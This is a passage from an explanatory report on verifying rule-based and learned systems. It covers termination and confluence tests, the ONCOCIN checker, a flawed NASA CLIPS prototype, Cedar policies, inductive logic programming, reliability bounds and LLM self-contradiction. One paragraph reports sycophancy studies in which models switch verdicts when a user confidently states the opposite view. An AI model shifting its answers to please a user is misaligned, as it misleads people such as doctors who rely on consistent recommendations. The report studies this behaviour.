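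Some kinds of rules are easier to check. The dosing program has only five possible facts (infected, allergic, recommended, forbidden and dispensed), which gives 32 possible working memories, so a computer can follow every firing order through all of them. Bailey, Dong and Ramamohanarao (1998) looked for the point at which termination stops being decidable for database rules in *Decidability and Undecidability Results for the Termination Problem of Active Database Rules*. In one of the two families of rule languages they studied, rules can update only single-column tables.

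Most designers need a quick test that never approves a bad set of rules, even if it sometimes rejects a good one. Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein published tests like this in 1992 for rules that a database runs automatically. The termination test uses a graph with a dot for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another if the first might trigger the second. If no path of arrows forms a loop, the rules must terminate. The confluence test checks that every pair of rules commutes, which means that neither rule can switch the other on or off or change the effect of the other's action.

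The tests are more useful when someone can draw the arrows more accurately. In *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (1994), Baralis and Widom give a banking example. One rule cuts the interest rate to 0% on any account with a balance below 500. Another raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and change the interest rate, so the 1992 method could not exclude an endless loop. Baralis and Widom instead check how the first rule's action affects the second rule's condition. An account whose rate has just become 0% can't have a rate between 1% and 2%, so they can remove that arrow, which rules out the loop. Their confluence test still rejects the pair because the first rule can switch off the second, even though every account ends up with the same rate in either order.

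When we apply the tests to the dosing program, the only arrow runs from rule 1 to rule 3, so the rules terminate. The confluence test flags rules 1 and 3, because rule 1 can switch rule 3 on, and rules 2 and 3, because rule 2 can switch rule 3 off. Only the second pair is a real problem, but a designer who checked both would find it.

Rules that depend on the absence of a fact are particularly hard to analyse. Rushby and Crow tried a standard confluence test from algebra, which finds the situations where two rules compete and checks that both choices lead to the same end. It failed on four short rules:

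- Replace A with B.
- Replace A with C.
- Replace B with D.
- Replace C with D, unless E is present.

Starting from A alone, both routes end at D. Starting from A and E, one route ends at D and E, while the other gets stuck at C and E. The standard test misses this because it finds a conflict only between the first two rules, and it checks that conflict without E. Rushby and Crow met the same problem when they used salience to put a special case ahead of a general one.

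Designers can avoid this difficulty by letting rules only add facts and never test for the absence of one. Once a rule matches, it keeps matching until it fires, so the program reaches the same final facts whatever order the rules fire in. The program also stops if the list of possible facts is finite. Adding more rules of this kind preserves both properties. In the dosing program, designers would add the rule "if the record states that the patient has no allergy, clear D" and change rule 3 to "if D is recommended and cleared, dispense it". The program then won't dispense D while the patient's allergy field is blank.

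Even when rules aren't confluent, designers can sometimes prove that a particular property holds in every firing order, which Rushby and Crow call weak verification. They show that the property is true of the initial working memory and that no rule can make it false. In the revised dosing program, the property could be "D is cleared or dispensed only if the record states that the patient has no allergy". This is true at the start, because the program hasn't cleared or dispensed anything yet, and each rule preserves it. A colleague who adds a rule needs to check only the new one. The proof fails for the original program because, although "D is never both dispensed and forbidden" is true at the start, rule 2 can make it false by firing after rule 3.

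### Tabulating the combinations

Other checks look for suspicious patterns in the rules without running them. In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors at Stanford on experimental cancer treatments. The checker was probably the first of its kind, according to Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey from 1994. It looked for four patterns:

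- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give incompatible results, as the original dosing rules do for patient A.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions. "Infected patients with a fever get D" adds nothing to "infected patients get D".
- Missing rule: a situation needs a result and no rule provides one. The two original dosing rules give no recommendation for a patient who is neither infected nor allergic.

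The checker first sorts the rules into groups that settle the same question in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group it lists the conditions that the rules mention, makes a table with a row for every combination of their values, and enters the rules that apply in each row. Suwa and colleagues show it at work on the dose of Cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, after someone had added one rule and deleted another. The rules use three conditions, so the table has eight rows:

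| Do blood counts allow a full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since major radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 80 | |
| no | yes | yes | 67 and 667 | redundant |
| yes | yes | no | 76 | |
| no | yes | no | none | missing |
| yes | no | yes | 82 | |
| no | no | yes | 69 and 600 | conflict |
| yes | no | no | 76 | |
| no | no | no | none | missing |

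Rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN uses only when no ordinary rule applies, so it doesn't conflict with rules 80 and 82. Rules 69 and 600 do conflict. Both start from the previous dose or 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, whichever is less, but only rule 69 then reduces the dose because of the patient's blood counts. ONCOCIN stops once one rule gives an answer, so the patient's dose would depend on which rule it happened to try first.

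The checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, which usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. Once, it proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single condition. The doctors and engineers found the tables much easier to read than the rules.

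Suwa and colleagues regard conflict as certain to be an error, but not redundancy or subsumption. In a program that adds up evidence, redundant rules count the same evidence twice. In other programs, they do no harm until someone changes one and forgets the other. A missing rule may be unnecessary because no patient could match its conditions. An expert therefore has to review the findings.

Tables like this double in size with each added yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions give 1,024 rows and thirty give about a billion. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because each covered one question in one context, and the checker split any that were too big to display. A program can find conflicts without the whole table by comparing rules two at a time, and 104 rules make only 5,356 pairs. Missing rules are harder to find because any row could lack one.

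Comparing rules directly also misses conflicts that arise through a chain of rules. For example, one rule might conclude "infected" from a positive blood culture, and another might conclude "allergic" from an earlier rash. Neither rule mentions D, but a patient with a positive culture and an earlier rash has the same problem as patient A. KB-Reducer, a tool from AT&T Bell Laboratories that Preece describes, works forwards from the inputs and records every combination that leads to each conclusion. It would find that a positive culture leads to "recommend D" and a rash to "forbid D", and would warn a designer who had declared these conclusions incompatible. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes another program, which added further patterns to the list, including rules that trigger each other in a circle and conditions that nothing can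 satisfy.

Tools of this kind have found faults in rule bases that companies were already using. But they treat rules as statements and ignore the order in which the rules fire. Preece considered this approach too rough for production languages like CLIPS, because programmers often write procedures in these languages.

### The manoeuvring unit

Rushby and Crow's own study shows how badly such a procedure can go wrong. NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly free of the shuttle. It had two sides, A and B, each with electronics that turned hand-control commands into thruster commands. The sides shared the work in primary mode, and one side could run the unit alone in backup mode. Astronauts had to find and isolate faults themselves, and NASA wanted to know whether AI could do it for them. The program Rushby and Crow examined was a demonstration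 prototype for a simplified model of the unit, and nobody had tested it exhaustively.

It had 104 CLIPS rules. Of these, 73 listed the correct thruster settings for each command, 14 handled recovery from a fault, 7 tested the tanks and thrusters, and 10 printed messages or ran the demonstration. If the actual settings differed from the correct ones, the program was supposed to follow a fixed procedure:

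1. Mark the side with the wrong settings as suspect.
2. Test both sides in backup mode, starting with the suspect one.
3. If only one side passes, use it. If both pass, use the side that was not suspect. If neither passes, call for help.

Rushby and Crow wanted to prove that the program always took these steps in this order. They wanted the proof, like the one for the revised dosing program, not to depend on conflict resolution, but they could not even reconcile the program's behavior with its rules. After the program had marked a side as suspect, two groups of rules matched at once. One tested the side in backup mode and recorded a failure if the settings were wrong. The other declared the side good if no failure was recorded. A successful test left no record, so the program could not distinguish a side that had passed from one it had not yet tested. Rule 3 of the dosing program has the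 same flaw, because it treats "not forbidden yet" as "safe".

The program worked only because its authors had put the test rules earlier in the file. The copy of CLIPS they used happened to fire earlier rules first when there was a tie, although, according to the documentation, programmers should not rely on this order. Rushby and Crow confirmed this explanation by experiment. They gave the program a side A that was faulty in both modes and a command to pitch in the negative direction. With the rules in their original order, the program marked side A as suspect, tested it and found it bad. When they moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules, without changing any rule, the program marked side A as suspect but never tested it, and declared it good.

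They also found gaps in the program's coverage. When there was no command, it went into an endless loop, so it couldn't detect a thruster firing when it shouldn't. When there were two commands at once, none of the test rules matched, and the program reported that everything was working without having tested anything. Simpler mistakes remained too. Four rules had a setting switched off that was on in all the similar rules, and one rule recorded "checking thruster" where others looked for "checking thrusters". CLIPS accepted the misspelling because it let programmers create new facts without declaring them first.

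Rushby and Crow rewrote the program in about 100 lines of BASIC to check that they had understood it. The matching CLIPS code took 1,467 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Both figures leave out the seven rules for tanks and thrusters. Most of the difference came from 72 nearly identical rules that compared commands with thruster settings. A language with reusable procedures can make these comparisons with one procedure and a table.

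Rushby and Crow conceded that the task suited rules badly. It was a fixed sequence of steps requiring almost no expert judgement, and they doubted that the program counted as AI. They also accepted that the order of firing usually matters little when the task is suitable. ONCOCIN supports this, since each of its rules fills in one value and order matters only where the table shows a conflict. Rushby and Crow agreed that the program's worst error came from ignoring the documentation, but they noticed that most of the examples in the standard CLIPS textbook were procedures like this one. They called it "a dangerous delusion" that people can understand rule-based programs without thinking about how they run. We can't tell from one prototype how many other programs had the same fault, but its programmers' mistaken assumption was easy to make, because every run on their copy of CLIPS would have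 confirmed it.

For this reason Rushby and Crow suggested a testing mode for CLIPS that would randomly order rules of equal salience triggered by the same pattern. In some runs the program would then probably have declared the faulty side good without a test, and its programmers could have noticed. The mode would not help with the original dosing program, because different facts trigger rules 1 and 2, and CLIPS first runs the rule with the newer fact. A tester would have to enter patient A's infection and allergy in both orders.

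### Decision tables and policy languages

Current tools mostly deal with order by limiting what rules can do. Many businesses write rules directly as decision tables, much like those ONCOCIN's checker produced. Decision Model and Notation, an industry standard for such tables, requires the author to choose what happens when several rows match. Under the "unique" policy, overlapping rows are an error, so a checker can report the clash over patient A before anyone uses the table. Under the "first" policy, the program uses the first row that matches. Putting the allergy row first protects patient A, but anyone who later reorders the rows can undo this.

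Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, makes order irrelevant. People use it to write policies about who may do what in a computer system, and *Cedar* (2024) reports that Amazon Web Services uses it at scale. The dosing rules would look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"giveD", resource)
when { resource.infected };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"giveD", resource)
when { resource.allergic };
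```

Here the principal is whoever asks to give the drug, and the resource is the patient. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar checks each policy against the request and refuses the request if any "forbid" policy applies or if no "permit" policy does. Patient A therefore never gets D, whatever order the policies are in. The policies can't add facts that trigger other policies, so they can't form an endless cycle.

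This also makes it easy to predict what a new policy can do. A new "permit" can allow more requests but can't override an existing "forbid", and a new "forbid" can only block more. As long as the allergy policy stays in place and works, adding policies can't break rule 2. Adding too many "forbid" policies can still break rule 1 by leaving infected patients untreated.

Cedar's designers left out features that would make policies hard to analyse, so a program can translate any set of policies into a formula for an SMT solver. The translation is sound, complete and decidable. If a colleague changes the allergy policy so that it no longer applies in intensive care, an engineer can use the solver to find a request that the new policies allow and the old ones refuse, such as one for an infected, allergic patient in intensive care. If the two sets of policies give the same answer to every possible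 request, the solver can prove that they are equivalent.

Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, which can be dangerous. If patient A's record has no allergy field, the "forbid" policy fails when it tries to read the field, and the "permit" policy then allows drug D. Cedar's separate validator can catch this mistake in advance if someone has declared the field optional. The author can then add a policy that forbids D whenever the field is absent.

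Cedar's engineers also wrote a model of the language in Lean, proved properties of the model, and compared it with the working code on many random inputs. In December 2025 Amazon previewed a service that uses Cedar policies to decide which tools an AI agent may use. The service enforces the policies outside the language model, so the agent's output can't override a "forbid". The policies control only actions that go through the service.

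## What does a learner that fits its examples guarantee about new cases?

Fitting the examples does not, by itself, guarantee anything about other cases. To guarantee more, designers can prove that the learned model obeys a stated rule. This is practical for decision trees, if-then rules and logic programs, because people and provers can read them. Designers can also show statistically that a model is probably right about most cases, but this requires random examples from the population the program will serve.

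### Two models that fit the same patients

Suppose a hospital trains the dosing program on the records of several thousand past patients, who fall into three groups:

| Infected? | Allergic? | Doctors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | give D |
| no | yes | withhold D |
| no | no | withhold D |

None of these patients was both infected and allergic. Two models fit every record. The short rule gives D to all infected patients, while the cautious rule gives D only to infected patients who are not allergic. They disagree only about patient A, and ten thousand more records of the same three kinds would not show which is right. The number of models that fit grows quickly as the records include more attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow 1,024 combinations. If the records cover 300 of them, a model can give either answer for each of the other 724, so 2⁷²⁴ different models fit every record.

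The learner's inductive bias determines which of the two rules it learns. A typical decision-tree learner picks the question that best separates the treated patients from the untreated ones, and stops when every branch contains only one group. "Infected?" separates them perfectly, so the tree includes no question about allergies and the program learns the short rule.

Programs that learn if-then rules can search in two directions. A top-down learner starts with "give D to everyone" and adds conditions until the rule excludes all the untreated patients. Adding "infected" is enough, so it also produces the short rule. A bottom-up learner starts with the full record of one treated patient and drops only the conditions that other treated patients don't share. All the treated patients were infected and free of allergies, so it keeps both conditions and produces the cautious rule. *Inductive Logic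 Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) says that bottom-up methods are typically very fast and that top-down methods find short programs more easily. A programmer could choose a method for its speed or its short programs without knowing that the choice decides whether patient A gets the drug.

Bottom-up learning isn't safer in general. If all the treated patients happened to be under 70, the learned rule would include that condition too, and would withhold D from an infected patient of 80.

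### Learning rules from examples and background knowledge

Inductive logic programming (ILP) gives designers a way to tell the learner what they already know. They supply background knowledge B, such as patients' records and general facts, along with positive examples E⁺ ("patient 1 gets D") and negative examples E⁻ (statements of the same form that are false). The program then searches for a model M, a set of rules that meets two conditions:

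- B and M together entail every example in E⁺.
- B and M together entail no example in E⁻.

Cropper and Dumančić call these conditions completeness and consistency. Here they amount to fit.

One of their examples shows how a program can learn an exception. Three ordinary birds fly, and Doris, a penguin, does not. The background states that penguins are birds. From this an ILP system can learn the rule

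```
flies(A) :- bird(A), not penguin(A).
```

which means that A flies if A is a bird and not a penguin. The dosing program could learn the cautious rule in the same way, but only if the hospital had a counterpart to Doris, an infected and allergic patient from whom doctors withheld D.

As in the production rules, a "not" condition is also true when information is missing, so a learned rule with the condition "not allergic" would give D to a patient whose allergy field is blank. Designers can prevent this in the same way, by recording "no allergy" as a separate fact and letting the learner use only that fact.

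In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2021) compare ILP with deep learning and use two further conditions. A model is weakly consistent if no contradiction follows from B and M, and strongly consistent if none follows from B, M and E⁺ together. Other texts use "strong consistency" for a condition on the negative examples. Suppose the background includes rule 2, which withholds D from allergic patients, and the positive examples include a doctor's mistaken decision to give D to an allergic patient. No model can then be strongly consistent, because the background and the examples already contradict each other, but the cautious rule is still weakly consistent.

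### When a background rule is binding

To make a learned model obey a specification, Leech and colleagues suggest writing the specification in logic and adding it to the background. Cropper and Dumančić give a banking example, in which a constraint prevents two companies from lending to each other if they have the same parent company. Rule 2 would look like this:

```
:- gets_d(X), allergic(X).
```

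A rule with nothing before the `:-` sign is a constraint. This one means that no patient can both get D and be allergic. The learner must reject any model that contradicts this constraint.

This is weaker than it sounds because the short rule and the constraint, like the two original dosing rules, conflict only once someone enters patient A's record. If the background contains only the hospital's past patients, the short rule breaks no constraint and the learner can still return it. The designers can prevent this by adding an imaginary patient who is infected and allergic to the background, without saying what the doctors decided. The short rule would give this patient D, which breaks the constraint, so the learner has to reject the rule. When a rule depends only on a few yes-or-no fields, adding one imaginary patient for each combination of answers makes the constraint cover everybody.

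Real records contain mistakes, so most ILP systems don't require a perfect fit. They search for a model that entails as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible, and some also penalise long rules. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, a 2018 paper on one such system, describes this as weighing coverage of the examples against complexity. Suppose a learner adds one penalty point for each condition in a rule and one for each patient the rule gets wrong. If the records include a single infected and allergic patient who did not get D, the short rule scores two points, one for its condition and one for its mistake. The cautious rule also scores two, for its two conditions, so one real patient A is not enough to make the learner prefer it. Designers who express rule 2 only through examples are therefore, as Leech and colleagues put it, nudging the learner,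 and the rule it learns may still break rule 2.

Probabilistic ILP attaches probabilities to facts or rules, and its models can violate even weak consistency. For example, a program that treats rule 2 as 98% certain is not guaranteed to follow it.

An incomplete search can miss a model that satisfies every condition. Cropper and Dumančić describe this problem in TILDE, which builds logical decision trees one condition at a time. If a good rule needs several new conditions and none of them helps until all are present, TILDE can end up with a worse rule. This failure is fairly harmless when the learner enforces its constraints strictly, because the designers get no model instead of a dangerous one. But a learner that tolerates errors may return the worse rule without warning.

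Sometimes no suitable model exists, and detecting this is also hard. *On the Complexity of Inductively Learning Guarded Rules* (2021) formally defines the problem of deciding whether one exists and places one version of it in a complexity class that researchers believe is harder than checking whether propositional statements are consistent. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) gives an exact condition for a solution to exist when programs attach degrees of certainty to their rules.

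### Checking a learned model

Because a constraint may have no effect, designers should also check the finished model. This is easy for a single decision tree. Each path from the top of the tree to a recommendation is a list of conditions, so a program can search the paths that end in "give D" for one that an allergic patient could follow. The tree for the short rule has the path "infected: yes", which patient A follows. In a tree for the cautious rule, the only path to "give D" is "allergic: no, infected: yes", which no allergic patient can follow.

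For a logic program, Leech and colleagues describe a proof by contradiction. A prover adds the denial of the specification to the learned program and tries to derive a contradiction. For rule 2 and the cautious rule, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some allergic patient, p, gets D.
2. The program gives D only to patients who are infected and not allergic, so p is not allergic.
3. This contradicts line 1, so there is no such patient.

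With the short rule, line 2 shows only that p is infected, so there is no contradiction and the prover has found patient A. Line 2 depends on the assumption that the program gives D only when the learned rule applies. The engineer must add this assumption, because the rule specifies cases in which to give D but does not exclude others. Logic programs normally work this way, but the assumption is not built into classical logic.

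The check always finishes if the program is in Datalog, a restricted logic language without lists or other nested data. For richer languages, as for unrestricted production rules, no method can settle every question. Leech and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method is quick in every case. They add that ILP models are often easy to check in practice.

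Many applications combine hundreds of trees into an ensemble, which is usually more accurate than one tree but harder to check. Suppose three trees vote on each patient. One follows the short rule, one gives D to anyone with a fever, and one follows the cautious rule. If patient A has a fever, the trees vote two to one to give D, even though one tree obeys rule 2. If two of the three trees obeyed rule 2, the ensemble would too, whatever the third tree did.

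A hundred trees of eight leaves each have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves, too many to list. An engineer can instead encode the ensemble and the rule as constraints for an SMT solver: the patient reaches exactly one leaf in every tree, the patient meets all the conditions on the way there, the votes add up to "give D", and the patient is allergic. If the solver proves that no patient satisfies all of these constraints, the ensemble conforms to rule 2. If such a patient exists, the solver can produce a counterexample. Large ensembles may still take too long to check.

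If a learned logic program fails the check, engineers can add the missing condition by hand and run the check again. They can do this only where the data consist of clear symbols such as "allergic". Leech and colleagues concede that ILP is limited to such data and lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks.

### How many examples are enough?

A specification such as rule 2 covers only one kind of mistake. To limit mistakes in general, designers can use a sample bound, which gives a number of examples that is enough to make a badly wrong model unlikely. Let H be the number of models that the learner can choose from, ε the error rate that the designers will tolerate, and δ the risk they accept of ending up with a worse model. The derivation has five steps:

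1. Call a model bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of the population.
2. A bad model is right about one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
3. It is right about m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
4. There are at most H bad models, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most H(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than H·e^(−εm).
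5. This is at most δ if m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For example, a rule might join conditions on ten yes-or-no attributes with "and". Each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are H = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. If the designers will tolerate a 5% error rate and a 1% risk of exceeding it, they need m ≥ (10.99 + 4.61) / 0.05 = 312 examples.

The 59,049 rules include both dosing rules. If one patient in 10,000 is infected and allergic, as in the earlier testing example, the short rule has an error rate of 0.01%, well below the 5% target. To exclude the short rule, the designers would have to set ε just below one in 10,000, which requires about 156,000 examples.

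The bound also shows how much inductive bias helps. If the learner could choose any model over ten attributes, H would be 2¹⁰²⁴ and the bound would require 14,288 examples, about 14 times the 1,024 possible combinations. Cropper and Dumančić explain that searching a smaller set of models leads to fewer errors, provided that the set contains the right one. But to narrow the set enough to be sure that the learner picks the cautious rule, designers would almost have to write the rule themselves.

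The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The examples are independent random draws from the population that the program will serve.
- The decisions attached to them are the right ones. If the doctors were wrong, a low error rate means that the model will usually repeat their mistakes.
- The designers fixed the set of models before looking at the data.
- The learner found a model that fits every example.

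The last assumption often fails when records are noisy. A similar argument then limits the gap between the error rate on the examples and the error rate in the population. With the same 59,049 rules, about 3,100 examples are enough for 99% confidence that the population error rate is at most five percentage points above the rate on the examples.

### What a clean test record supports

Designers can also test the finished model on new cases. If it fails on a fraction p of the population, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The designers want this probability to be no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence they need. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives

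n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

A learner must pass 2,995 tests, or about 3,000, without a failure to give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a thousand.

This formula doesn't include the number of possible models, because the designers have already chosen one and are testing it on cases they didn't use to choose it. To show with 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, they need 90 tests without an error. The same guarantee from training data takes 312 examples, because the designers use the same records both to choose the model and to check it.

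Some systems need far lower failure rates. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same reasoning, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need about 34 years.

Two papers from 1993 argued that no available method avoided this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two popular shortcuts. One was to fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experiment, the failure rate of a program fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. Butler and Finelli extended the curve and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in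 a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years on its own. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would imply. Different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence at failure rates this low. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts, a century of testing would probably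 not reveal it.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, but a dosing program might handle one patient an hour. If each test of the dosing program takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time by their figures is about 32 years instead of more than a million, and several computers could share the work. Someone would still have to decide whether each recommended dose was right.

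Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior beliefs and update them with evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 clean hours, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a million clean hours, and can test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed in the million before the test began.

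Littlewood and Strigini then consider what evidence could support such a strong belief. A good record with the same development method adds little. Even if the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no earlier opinion of it should give it only an 11/12 probability of succeeding again. A proof can contain errors, and its formal description of the program and its surroundings may be wrong. Combining all the evidence helps, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude required. They conclude that designers should, where possible, arrange the software's surroundings so that they don't require such high reliability. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

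### Replies that use prior evidence

Later researchers accepted the arithmetic but looked for careful ways to use what an assessor knows before testing. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result compatible with them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two forms of such belief: the assessor might have some confidence that a system is free of catastrophic failures, or be "90% confident" that their probability is below one in a thousand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of such partial beliefs about the failure rate.

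A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the dosing program never fails, perhaps because of a proof, and has no idea about the failure rate otherwise. The program then passes 3,000 tests. If the failure rate in the bad case is x, and u = (1 − x)³⁰⁰⁰, the probability that it passes the next 3,000 is

(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

The assessor doesn't know the failure rate x, so we use the value that gives the lowest probability of passing the next tests. A program with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate would probably pass the next tests too. The worst value lies between these, at about one failure in 4,200 cases, and gives a probability of 97.4%. With no prior belief, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 50%. The assessor's probability never falls below 90%, however long the future run.

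Nearly all of this gain comes from the initial 90%, so the assessor has to justify that number. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said they would emphasize confidence more if they rewrote their paper. They argued that good engineering practice is better evidence that a program is perfect than that its failure rate is below a particular number. But they complained that nobody collects statistics on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without those statistics, it is hard to say whether a proof should make an assessor 90% sure or 99.9% sure.

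They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support claims of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the program that judges the test results is correct.

The assumption that tests are independent remains a weak point. If the 3,000 test cases are really 300 patients on ten successive days, the program may treat each patient in much the same way every day, and the tests provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can make a significant difference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that more failure-free runs can eventually lower the confidence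 a conservative assessor can claim, if the assessor has only weak prior evidence and allows for correlated tests. A very long failure-free sequence might also come from a system that is not quite good enough but whose runs tend to repeat each other's results.

### When the population changes

The sample bound and the testing bound both assume that future patients come from the same population as the recorded or tested ones. Suppose the hospital sends the dosing program to an allergy clinic. In the old population, one patient in 10,000 was both infected and allergic, but at the clinic the proportion is one in 20. The short rule's error rate rises from 0.01% to 5%, even though the rule has not changed.

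The bounds still hold in a weaker form if designers know how much the population has changed. If no kind of patient is more than r times as common as before, the failure rate can grow at most r-fold. At the clinic, r is at least 500, so a tested limit of one in a thousand becomes one in two at best. The 5% limit from the 312 examples becomes more than 100%, so it no longer restricts the failure rate. If the clinic sees a kind of patient that the old population never included, no value of r is large enough. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in general in 1993, when they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

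Designers can make their test results more applicable to other hospitals by testing each group of patients separately. About 3,000 tests without a failure on infected, allergic patients would support a failure rate below one in a thousand within that group, however common such patients are at the next hospital. This still assumes that patients in the group are similar at both hospitals. A proof that the model conforms to rule 2 doesn't need this assumption, because it covers every possible record.

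## How often do large language models contradict themselves?

Leading models rarely contradict themselves when someone repeats a clear question word for word. They do so more often when the second question rewords or negates the first, and on some tests of negation they fail about half the time. No ordinary language model is guaranteed to avoid contradictions, because nothing in the network checks one answer against another.

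### Why a network can contradict itself

A language model computes each answer from its prompt, the text it receives. Suppose three doctors open separate conversations, paste in both dosing rules and patient A's record, and ask:

- Should patient A get drug D?
- Should we give drug D to patient A?
- Should we withhold drug D from patient A?

Each question enters the network as a different list of numbers and starts a separate calculation. The weights are the same each time, so the answers will often agree. But the program has no store of beliefs to check for conflicts, as a solver checks a set of rules, so it might answer "no" to both the first question and the third.

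Random sampling adds variation. The network gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "no" has a 95% chance, two runs of the same question will disagree 9.5% of the time. Designers can make the program always pick the most probable piece, but the answers to the doctors' three questions can still conflict because the questions are different inputs.

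Training doesn't impose consistency directly either. Models first learn to predict the next word of existing text. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can teach a model that "alcohol" is a sensible ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but doesn't directly teach it that "alcohol" should be unlikely after "When driving, it is safe to drink". The model has to learn how the two sentences are related from other text.

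Within one conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of its prompt, which helps it stay consistent. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, put moral questions to eleven models and then asked for the verdict again. A model that could see its first answer changed its verdict much less often than if it had answered afresh. One line from the user could undo this. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, the rate of changed verdicts rose by 38 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini but did not change for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For the other models, it generally rose most on questions where their own answers were already split. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. But two doctors asking about the same patient might get different recommendations if one of them adds "I'm fairly sure this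 patient can have it."

### What the tests measure

Researchers test five main properties:

| Property | Requirement | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation get opposite answers | "No" to both "Should A get D?" and "Should we withhold D from A?" |
| Implication | A model that accepts a statement also accepts what it entails | A is allergic to penicillin, but A has no allergies |
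| Transitivity | The same, for a chain of two steps | D is a penicillin and every penicillin is an antibiotic, but D is not an antibiotic |
| Mutual exclusion | A model never accepts two incompatible statements | A's only dose today should be 5 mg, and it should be 10 mg |
| Invariance under rewording | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer | "Yes" to "Should A get D?" and "no" to "Should we give D to A?" |

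The simplest score is the share of question groups without a violation. For rewording, *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a more lenient score, the share of wordings that produce the most common answer. If eight of ten wordings produce "no" and two produce "yes", the model scores 0.8 on this measure, but the group counts as a violation under the simplest score.

Richardson and colleagues score the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. Let p be the probability that the model accepts one statement and q the probability that it accepts another. If the two events are independent, then:

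- the first implies the second with probability 1 − p(1 − q);
- the model accepts exactly one of them, as negation requires, with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

A model that assigned every statement a probability of one half would score 0.75 on implication and 0.5 on negation, so a model must score higher than that to pass. Suppose a model gives 80% to "patient A is allergic to D" and 60% to "patient A must not get D". Its implication score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, which is below 0.75, so it fails on implication.

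A model's accuracy doesn't show how often it contradicts itself. Suppose a hospital asks a model the same yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients, in five wordings, and 20 of the 500 answers are wrong. The model's accuracy is 96%. If the wrong answers are all five answers about each of four patients, the model never contradicts itself. If there is one wrong answer about each of 20 patients, it contradicts itself about a fifth of the patients.

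### Repeating and rewording a question

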